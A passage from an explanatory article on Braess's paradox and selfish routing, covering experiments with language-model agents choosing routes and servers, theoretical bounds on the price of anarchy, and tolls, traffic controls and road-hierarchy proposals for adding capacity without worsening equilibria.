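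If that is right, the ants are not reacting to congestion, and their traffic need not be an equilibrium. The experiment did not test whether a single leader could have saved time by taking another path. It also used a layout the researchers found by trial and error, so it is weak evidence of how often ants meet the problem in nature.

### Language models on Braess's own network

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) repeated the 18-player experiment with AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, chose a route for each player in response to a separate request. The costs and most of the instructions were the same as for the human players.

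The agents had no memory of their own, so the researchers had to decide how to tell them about earlier rounds. They tried eight ways. An agent received either a full transcript, including its own earlier answers, or a short summary. It learned either its payoff or its regret, meaning how much better it could have done in that round by taking the best route. And it saw either everyone's choices or only its own. This made an enormous difference to how many agents took the shortcut:

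| Players | Average number on the shortcut, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 18.0 |
| People | 14.8 |
| Two standard learning algorithms | 13.8 and 13.9 |
| GPT-4o: transcript, payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o: summary, payoffs, everyone's choices | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o: transcript, regret, own choices | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o: summary, regret, own choices | 17.7 |

Agents with summaries came closest to the theory's predictions. Without the shortcut, about 40% of them took the less crowded route in a typical round, a split that gives a cost of about 304 per trip, close to the predicted 300. With the shortcut, the cost for the agents in the last row of the table was about 357, close to the predicted 360. These agents therefore showed the paradox more fully than people did.

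Agents with full transcripts tended to crowd onto the same route. When there was no shortcut, only about 15% of them took the less crowded route, and a trip at that split costs about 344, so they did badly even before the upgrade. Goodyear and colleagues found that agents with summaries earned much more than agents with transcripts when there was no shortcut, and generally less when there was one. The upgrade therefore did the most harm to the agents with summaries, which had been sharing the roads well without it.

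This is a direct test of the paradox, with separate runs on the network before and after the upgrade. But it covers one model, now two years old, and Braess's network is a standard textbook example that may have been in the model's training data.

### A warning that fills the wrong road

More recent experiments test what happens when many copies of one model get the same message. They show that AI agents can waste capacity for a different reason, though they don't compare equilibria before and after an upgrade.

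Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 agents, all using a small GPT model, a choice between two identical roads. A road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone is on it, so an even split takes 60. Each day for 60 days, the agents could see their own recent journeys and a message that went to everyone:

| Daily message | Average journey (minutes) |
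|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many others may follow it | 95 |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the jam moved with them. With the warning, about 96% stayed on the crowded road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. They kept doing so when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days.

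That outcome is not an equilibrium, because with 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent that switched alone would cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26. But a driver who leaves Braess's shortcut for an old route gains nothing. Theory predicts an even split between the two roads whichever message the agents receive, so the warning made them fail in a way the theory rules out.

The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the original model could reason before answering, journeys with the warning took 70 to 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another.

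People did much better than the agents. In 12 groups of 20 paid participants, journeys averaged 62 minutes, both with the travel times and with the tip and warning. Some people regularly took the road mentioned in the tip and others regularly avoided it, so their habits roughly cancelled out, whereas the agents' habits were nearly identical.

Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and agents in groups of 20, all of whom received the tip and the warning. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, because the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. Anyone who had delegated the choice to an agent would have done better to choose for themselves.

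### Sixteen agents and a repaired server

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, the same researchers (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied a case in which capacity actually increases. They gave each of 16 agents one job to finish within four rounds. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then handle six jobs a round. Server B could handle two jobs a round throughout. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as down after the repair.

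In the main test, nine agents still had jobs to finish when the last round began, and the two servers could complete eight. Some groups saw a record showing that a job had just succeeded on A. The researchers ran the test with five models:

| Model | Jobs completed without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.3 | 6.0 |
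| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.9 | 4.9 |

The first four models sent almost every job to A once they saw the record, which left B idle. Gemini erred in the other direction and sent about two thirds of its jobs to B, the smaller server.

Sending everything to A is not an equilibrium either, because an agent that joins eight others there has a two-thirds chance of success but would be certain to succeed on B. If seven agents choose A and two choose B, nobody gains by switching and all eight jobs get done. Even in the equilibrium where every agent chooses A with the same probability, 81%, they would complete 7.3 jobs on average. The agents didn't know that only nine of them were left, but Claude Haiku still chose A every time when told.

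The cause seems to be that identical prompts led the agents to answer in the same way. Ezaki and colleagues checked this by adding a random number to each prompt, without saying what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.3 jobs when the nine agents in a group had different numbers and 5.1 when they all had the same number, although the overall share of requests to A was almost unchanged. Gemini also did much better with different numbers, but Claude Haiku kept choosing A.

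The repair was not an example of Braess's paradox. The group could have completed only two jobs in the last round with A down, so even the crowded outcome of six was a large improvement. But in a version where the repaired server could handle only three jobs, showing GPT-6 Luna the record of the success cut the number of completed jobs from 4.7 to 3.8, out of a possible five. The better information lowered the group's output without changing the optimum, again because the agents crowded together and not because an equilibrium had become worse.

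### Are more sophisticated agents worse?

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. If too many try, the system overloads. An agent gains a point if it uses the resource when there is room or holds back when there isn't, and loses a point otherwise.

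Johnson compared five kinds of population, ranging from identical agents that never learn to a mix of different models that learn from experience and form groups. The simplest population overloaded the resource least often when it had room for fewer than about half of the agents, but the most sophisticated populations did best when there was more room, hardly ever overloading it.

However, the simplest population has a built-in advantage. Its agents don't use a language model to decide. Each requests the resource at random with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so on average their requests exactly match the capacity. The agents in the other populations never learn what the capacity is. With room for only one agent, simple probability gives these comparisons:

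| Seven agents, room for one | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Each requests with probability 1/7 (the simplest population) | 26% |
| Equilibrium in which all use the same odds | 37% |
| Different models that learn and form groups | 92% |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 94% |

The most sophisticated agents did far worse than the equilibrium, but about as well as agents that ignore the capacity and toss a fair coin. Fair coins would produce the same reversal at one half. With room for five agents, the coin-tossing agents would overload the resource only 6% of the time, compared with 36% for the simplest population, because they would usually leave some of it unused. Johnson notes that the agents that form groups also leave capacity unused when there is plenty. Counting only overloads therefore overstates how well they use the resource.

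The word "intelligence" in the title may also mislead. The language models are tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, and they only forecast the next number in a list of past demand. Separate code turns the forecast into a decision and handles the learning and the groups.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with larger commercial models, in groups of three or four with room for one or two. These agents did know the capacity. The more capable models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the less capable ones in 53.8%. If the agents had made requests at random, at a rate matched to the capacity, they would have overloaded it in only 26% of rounds with three agents and room for one, and 31% with four agents and room for two. Mori and Johnson give random-request figures only for these two settings.

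That benchmark describes what a planner would want, but selfish players would not keep to it. In the equilibrium where everyone uses the same odds, overloads would occur in 50% of rounds in the smaller setting and 57% in the larger. The less capable models therefore did about as badly as selfish play predicts, and only the more capable ones did clearly worse. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs also differed in other ways, so model size may not explain the difference.

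## How can capacity be added without making the equilibrium worse?

If an upgrade improves every link by enough, selfish users will be at least as well off in total as a planner could have made them before the upgrade. This holds for any network layout and any number of origins and destinations, as long as extra traffic never makes a link faster. Planners who can afford to upgrade only part of the network have to choose that part carefully, or change what drivers pay, what they know or where they may go.

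### Selfish traffic against twice the traffic

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that a network's equilibrium cost never exceeds the optimal cost of sending twice as much traffic between the same places. The result holds even when cost functions can be so steep that the price of anarchy has no upper bound. In Pigou's network with *x*ᵖ on the short road, one unit of selfish traffic costs 1, while the optimum for one unit approaches 0 as *p* grows. But the optimum for two units approaches 1, because the second unit has to take the long road.

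For the proof, let *f* be the equilibrium traffic and *g* any routing of twice as many trips. Suppose each link's cost is raised to the larger of ℓ(*x*) and its equilibrium cost ℓ(*f*). Every link, even an empty one, then costs at least as much as it did at equilibrium, so no route is cheaper than the trip drivers were making. At these raised costs, *g* must therefore cost at least 2*C*(*f*).

The raised costs overstate the true cost of *g*, but not by much. They change nothing on a link where *g* has at least as much traffic as *f*. Where *g* has less, they add at most ℓ(*f*) for each of fewer than *f* drivers, which is less than the link's share of *C*(*f*). Over all links, the overstatement is at most *C*(*f*), so

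$$C(g)\ \ge\ 2\,C(f)-C(f)\ =\ C(f).$$

In Pigou's original network, the best routing of two units puts 0.5 on the short road and 1.5 on the long one, for a total cost of 1.75. With the raised costs, each road costs at least 1 per unit, so the same routing costs 2. The raised costs therefore overstate the total by 0.25, which is less than the permitted 1.

If the optimum carries 1 + γ times the traffic instead of twice as much, the same proof shows that the equilibrium cost is at most 1/γ times the optimal cost. When drivers accept routes up to a fraction ε slower than the fastest, the doubling result weakens only by a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), or about 1.11 when ε is 5%. This result also holds, for the usual kinds of cost function, when a few large users share the network and each can split its traffic among routes. If each must use a single route, Roughgarden shows that no such bound holds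 in general.

### Doubling every capacity

The theorem compares two amounts of traffic, but it also applies to an upgrade. Suppose that each link's cost function changes from ℓ(*x*) to ½ℓ(*x*/2). Start with the old network at half its traffic, in equilibrium, and then put twice as much traffic on every link of the upgraded network. Each link now takes half as long as it did, so all routes keep their order and the traffic is still in equilibrium. Twice as many drivers spend half as long each, which leaves the total unchanged. By the theorem, that total is at most the old network's optimum for the full amount of traffic. (The 2007 survey by Roughgarden prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

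For queues, where the delay on a link with capacity *u* is 1/(*u* − *x*), this change doubles every capacity and makes the delay 1/(2*u* − *x*). Suppose one unit of traffic can use two links with capacities of 2 and 1. Selfish users all take the larger link and have a delay of 1, while a planner could cut the average to 0.91. Doubling both capacities cuts the selfish delay to 0.33. Raising every capacity by half guarantees an equilibrium cost of at most twice the old optimum.

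The guarantee assumes that every equilibrium after the upgrade has a finite delay. A queue that receives more traffic than it can handle grows forever, and some networks have both equilibria with such a queue and equilibria without one.

Road builders can't use this result directly, because ½ℓ(*x*/2) also halves the time it takes to drive an empty road, which extra lanes don't do. But they have a weaker guarantee when all traffic shares one origin and one destination. If they multiply the capacity of every road by the same factor *k*, so that ℓ(*x*) becomes ℓ(*x*/*k*), the average trip can't get longer. This is because travel times are the same as on the old roads with 1/*k* of the traffic, and less traffic never lengthens the trip in such a network.

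With several groups of drivers, shrinking every group by the same proportion still never lengthens the average trip. Let *V*(*t*) be the lowest Beckmann potential the network can have when every group is *t* times its normal size. A little extra traffic raises this minimum by its own travel time, so the slope of *V* is the total travel time that the normal number of drivers would have at volume *t*. Since the potential is bowl-shaped, *V* is too, and its slope never falls as *t* rises. The average trip time is this slope divided by the normal number of drivers, so it never rises as *t* falls.

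A local upgrade has no such protection, as an example with three towns shows. One unit of traffic goes from A to B, two from B to C and three from A to C. The roads A–B and B–C each take time *x*, where *x* is the traffic on that road. Drivers from A to C can go through B or use a bypass that always takes time 4.

| | A to B | B to C | A to C | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 1.50 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 18.50 |
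| **Capacity of A–B doubled** | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 19.00 |
| **Capacity of every road doubled** | 1.75 | 2.25 | 4.00 | 18.25 |

When only A–B is improved, some drivers leave the bypass for the route through B and clog B–C, which has no more room than before. If B–C is improved too, even more drivers leave the bypass, but B–C has room for them. The guarantee covers only the average, though, and people driving from A to B still have a longer trip than they did before the upgrades.

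### Where to build

*Avoiding the Braess paradox in non-cooperative networks* (Korilis, Lazar and Orda, 1999) gives designers of computer networks two ways to avoid the paradox. They can add capacity across the whole network instead of locally, or concentrate upgrades on direct connections between sources and destinations.

The three-town example supports the first rule for roads. The second rule holds when everyone makes the same trip, because a direct road can't slow anyone down in that case. It is less reliable when there are several overlapping trips. The road from A to B is a direct connection for one group, but improving it raised the total because drivers heading to C could use it too.

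In *Capacity allocation under noncooperative routing*, Korilis, Lazar and Orda (1997) studied how a designer should divide capacity among links so that the resulting equilibria are efficient. For roads that already exist, the usual question is how to spend a limited sum on improving them. In *The Network Improvement Problem for Equilibrium Routing*, Bhaskar, Ligett and Schulman (2018) study a model in which the travel time on a link with traffic *x* is (*x*/*c*)ⁿ + *b*, and each unit of money spent on the link raises its *c* by a fixed amount. The planner wants to minimize average travel time at equilibrium.

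One simple method is to work out which improvements and routes would be best if drivers obeyed orders, build those improvements, and then let drivers choose their own routes. The first step is a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently. If each road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic, the average trip takes at most 4/3 as long as it would under the best spending plan. This is because obedient drivers on the chosen network do at least as well as selfish drivers on any network the planner could afford, and selfish routing adds at most a third to the average travel time. Bhaskar and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

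This guarantee doesn't stop an upgrade from making the equilibrium worse. Suppose the budget can buy only the shortcut in the 1.4 network. A planner following the method would buy it, since it lowers the optimum, and drivers' trips would take longer. The planner should therefore compute the new equilibrium before building anything, and keep the money if that equilibrium is worse than the present one.

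Better algorithms exist for simpler layouts. If the routes share no links and travel times increase linearly with traffic, an efficient algorithm finds the best plan. On series-parallel networks, an algorithm can get as close to the best plan as desired. These networks are also immune to the paradox when all drivers make the same trip, so a poor plan wastes money but doesn't slow anyone down.

In *Complexity and Approximation of the Continuous Network Design Problem* (2013), the planner has no fixed budget and minimises the sum of travel and construction costs. Running two approximation algorithms and keeping the better result gives a stronger guarantee than either algorithm alone. Bhaskar and colleagues explain that the problem is easier when the planner starts with no existing roads, because an efficient algorithm can then find the exact optimum for one origin and one destination.

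### Tolls that make the optimum an equilibrium

Pigou suggested in 1920 that each driver should pay for the delay they cause to others. If a link carries *f*\* units of traffic at the optimum, this marginal-cost toll is *f*\*ℓ′(*f*\*), in units of travel time. Drivers who each minimise their own time plus toll then produce the optimal traffic pattern.

At the optimum of the 1.4 network, each congestible link carries 0.7 units and its travel time rises by 1 per unit, so its toll is 0.7. The other links need no toll because traffic doesn't increase their travel times.

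| | Travel time | Toll | Time plus toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut route (40% of drivers)** | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| **Old routes (60%)** | 2.10 | 0.70 | 2.80 |

With these tolls, no driver gains by switching routes, and the average travel time is 1.82 instead of 2.00. If a city charges such tolls both before and after an upgrade, selfish drivers are at the optimum each time, so the upgrade can't raise total travel time.

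The city has to update the tolls. The right toll before the shortcut opened was 0.5, because each congestible link carried half the drivers. If the city left it there, 80% of drivers would take the shortcut and the average travel time would be 1.90, the same as without the new road. A toll that always equals *x*ℓ′(*x*) at the current level of traffic would adjust by itself.

Drivers pay an average of 0.98 in this example. If the city returns the money in equal shares, each driver's net cost is 2.80 − 0.98 = 1.82, whichever route they take. Every driver is then better off than before the shortcut opened, including those whose trip now takes 2.10.

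This calculation treats everyone's time as equally valuable. Later researchers designed tolls for drivers who trade time against money at different rates, but a toll is still a greater burden on people with less money. Evidence from real cities is also hard to interpret. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* cites reviews that find the benefits of road pricing greater than its costs, but attributes most of the success to people driving less, often because they could use public transport. Reducing driving is a different benefit from moving the same drivers to better routes.

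### When the money does not come back

If a city can't refund its tolls, or spends them on something drivers don't value, drivers bear the toll as well as the travel time. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) proves that marginal-cost tolls never reduce the sum of toll and travel time when travel times are linear in traffic and everyone makes the same trip. In the 1.4 network, the tolls raise this sum from 2.00 to 2.80.

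The proof relies on an equivalence between tolls and traffic. On a link that takes *ax* + *b*, the toll at the optimum is *ax*, so a driver's time and toll add up to 2*ax* + *b*. Without a toll, the link would take that long if it carried twice the traffic. Tolled drivers therefore bear the same total as untolled drivers in the same network with twice the traffic, and extra traffic never shortens a trip. With two units of traffic and no tolls, a trip through the 1.4 network does take 2.80.

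Other tolls can still help. In the textbook version of Braess's network, a toll of 0.5 on the shortcut keeps everyone off it, so the trip takes 3/2 again instead of 2 and nobody pays the toll. In the 1.4 network, a toll of 0.9 also keeps everyone off the shortcut and brings the trip back to 1.90. Cole and colleagues proved that when each link's travel time is linear in its traffic, no set of unrefunded tolls does better than closing the right links. Without refunds, drivers in the 1.4 network therefore can't gain from the shortcut, even though it improves the optimum.

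Tolls become more powerful than closures when delays rise more steeply with traffic. In the smallest of Cole and colleagues' examples, two units of traffic use Braess's layout with a shortcut that adds no delay. The links leading to and from the shortcut have no delay up to 1.5 units of traffic, but a delay of 1 at 2 units. The other two links have a delay of 1 up to half a unit and 2 soon after that. Without a toll, everyone takes the shortcut and has a delay of 2. Closing the shortcut sends one unit over each old route, which overloads the other two links and leaves everyone's delay at 2. A toll of 1 on the shortcut leaves half the traffic there and a quarter on each old route. Everyone's total cost is then 1, either as a toll on the shortcut or as delay on an old route. In a network with *n* nodes, such tolls can beat the best closures by a factor of up to *n*/2, rounded down.

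Finding the best unrefunded tolls is as hard as finding the best closures, and with linear costs the same limit of 4/3 applies to efficient algorithms.

### Slowing a road on purpose

Planners can also slow a link without charging a toll, for example by adding a traffic signal. Such changes to the delays players face are called coordination mechanisms. A fixed delay is equivalent to a toll that can't be refunded, so by Cole and colleagues' result it does no better than closing links when each link's travel time is linear in its traffic.

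A delay that begins only when a road is full can achieve more. Suppose a barrier lets 40% of drivers onto the shortcut and makes it very slow for any more. The average trip then takes 1.82, as with tolls. However, each excluded driver could save 0.70 by getting in. If drivers can line up for places, the line will grow until the wait reaches 0.70. Everyone's trip will then take 2.10, longer than with no barrier. The barrier therefore works only if the city assigns places another way, such as by number plate or in turns.

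The limit must also suit the amount of traffic, which changes from hour to hour. The 2012 work on coordination mechanisms set the added delays before the amount of traffic was known, so even its best mechanism for two parallel linear roads can't bring the worst-case ratio down to 1.

### Directing some drivers and advising others

If a planner controls part of the traffic, such as a fleet of delivery vans, it can send those vehicles over the routes selfish drivers avoid. In the 1.4 network, everyone else will still take the shortcut. A planner who controls 20% of the traffic and divides it between the old routes brings the average trip down to 1.90, which just cancels the harm from the shortcut. Controlling 60% brings the average down to the optimum of 1.82.

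Roughgarden proved that, on parallel links, controlling a share γ of the traffic is enough to keep the total cost at or below 1/γ times the optimum for any cost functions. For some networks with several origins and destinations, no useful guarantee of this kind exists. The vans also have to accept slower trips than everyone else, so their owner needs a reason to cooperate.

Advising drivers is easier than controlling their routes, but they may ignore the advice. In the 1.4 network, a driver advised to take an old route at the optimum could save 0.70 by switching to the shortcut. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* cites a general proof that when each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, recommendations that everybody has an interest in following can lead only to the ordinary equilibrium.

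The paper therefore considers drivers that are not fully rational. Each driver is a Q-learner, a simple program that keeps a running estimate of how well each action has worked in each situation, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. Here the situation is the recommendation the driver has just received. A driver may have learned to prefer the shortcut after one recommendation and an old route after another, so a recommender with access to the driver's estimates can choose the recommendation that currently leads to the desired route. In simulations on Braess's network, this steered even large groups towards the optimum, and a larger set of possible recommendations gave the recommender more influence.

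The method depends on knowing how each agent will respond and on the agents continuing to treat the signals as meaningful. The paper predicts that it would fail with no-regret learners, which eventually settle on the shortcut whatever signals they receive. It might suit a fleet of automated cars whose software the recommender can inspect, but the simulations provide little evidence about human drivers.

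### Building a hierarchy of roads

In November 2026, Moreira and Zverovich suggested that networks with a clear hierarchy of roads may limit congestion better because they rarely produce the paradox. In their model, each step down the hierarchy multiplies a road's travel time when empty by *k* and the delay from each extra driver by *l*. The paradox can't occur if the two factors are equal or if *k* is small enough.

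For other values, they drew the classes of the five roads in Braess's layout at random, along with *k* and *l*. For each of the 35 combinations of distributions in their main comparison, the paradox was possible at some volume of traffic in less than 1% of networks. The share rose to 2.9% if lower-class roads were much slower when empty but clogged only slightly more easily.

Even a new motorway can lengthen trips in this model. In one of the paper's examples, *k* is 3, *l* is 9, and a link of the highest class joins two routes made up of roads from four different classes. Solving the model for this case shows that the new link lengthens the trip by at most about 0.001%. The simulations count every such case as an occurrence of the paradox, so they may overstate how often a hierarchy allows harm that drivers would notice.

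Planners should still be cautious about relying on the proposal, because it covers one layout with a single origin and destination and assumes that a road's class alone determines its travel time. Moreira and Zverovich warn against reading their percentages as estimates for real road networks.
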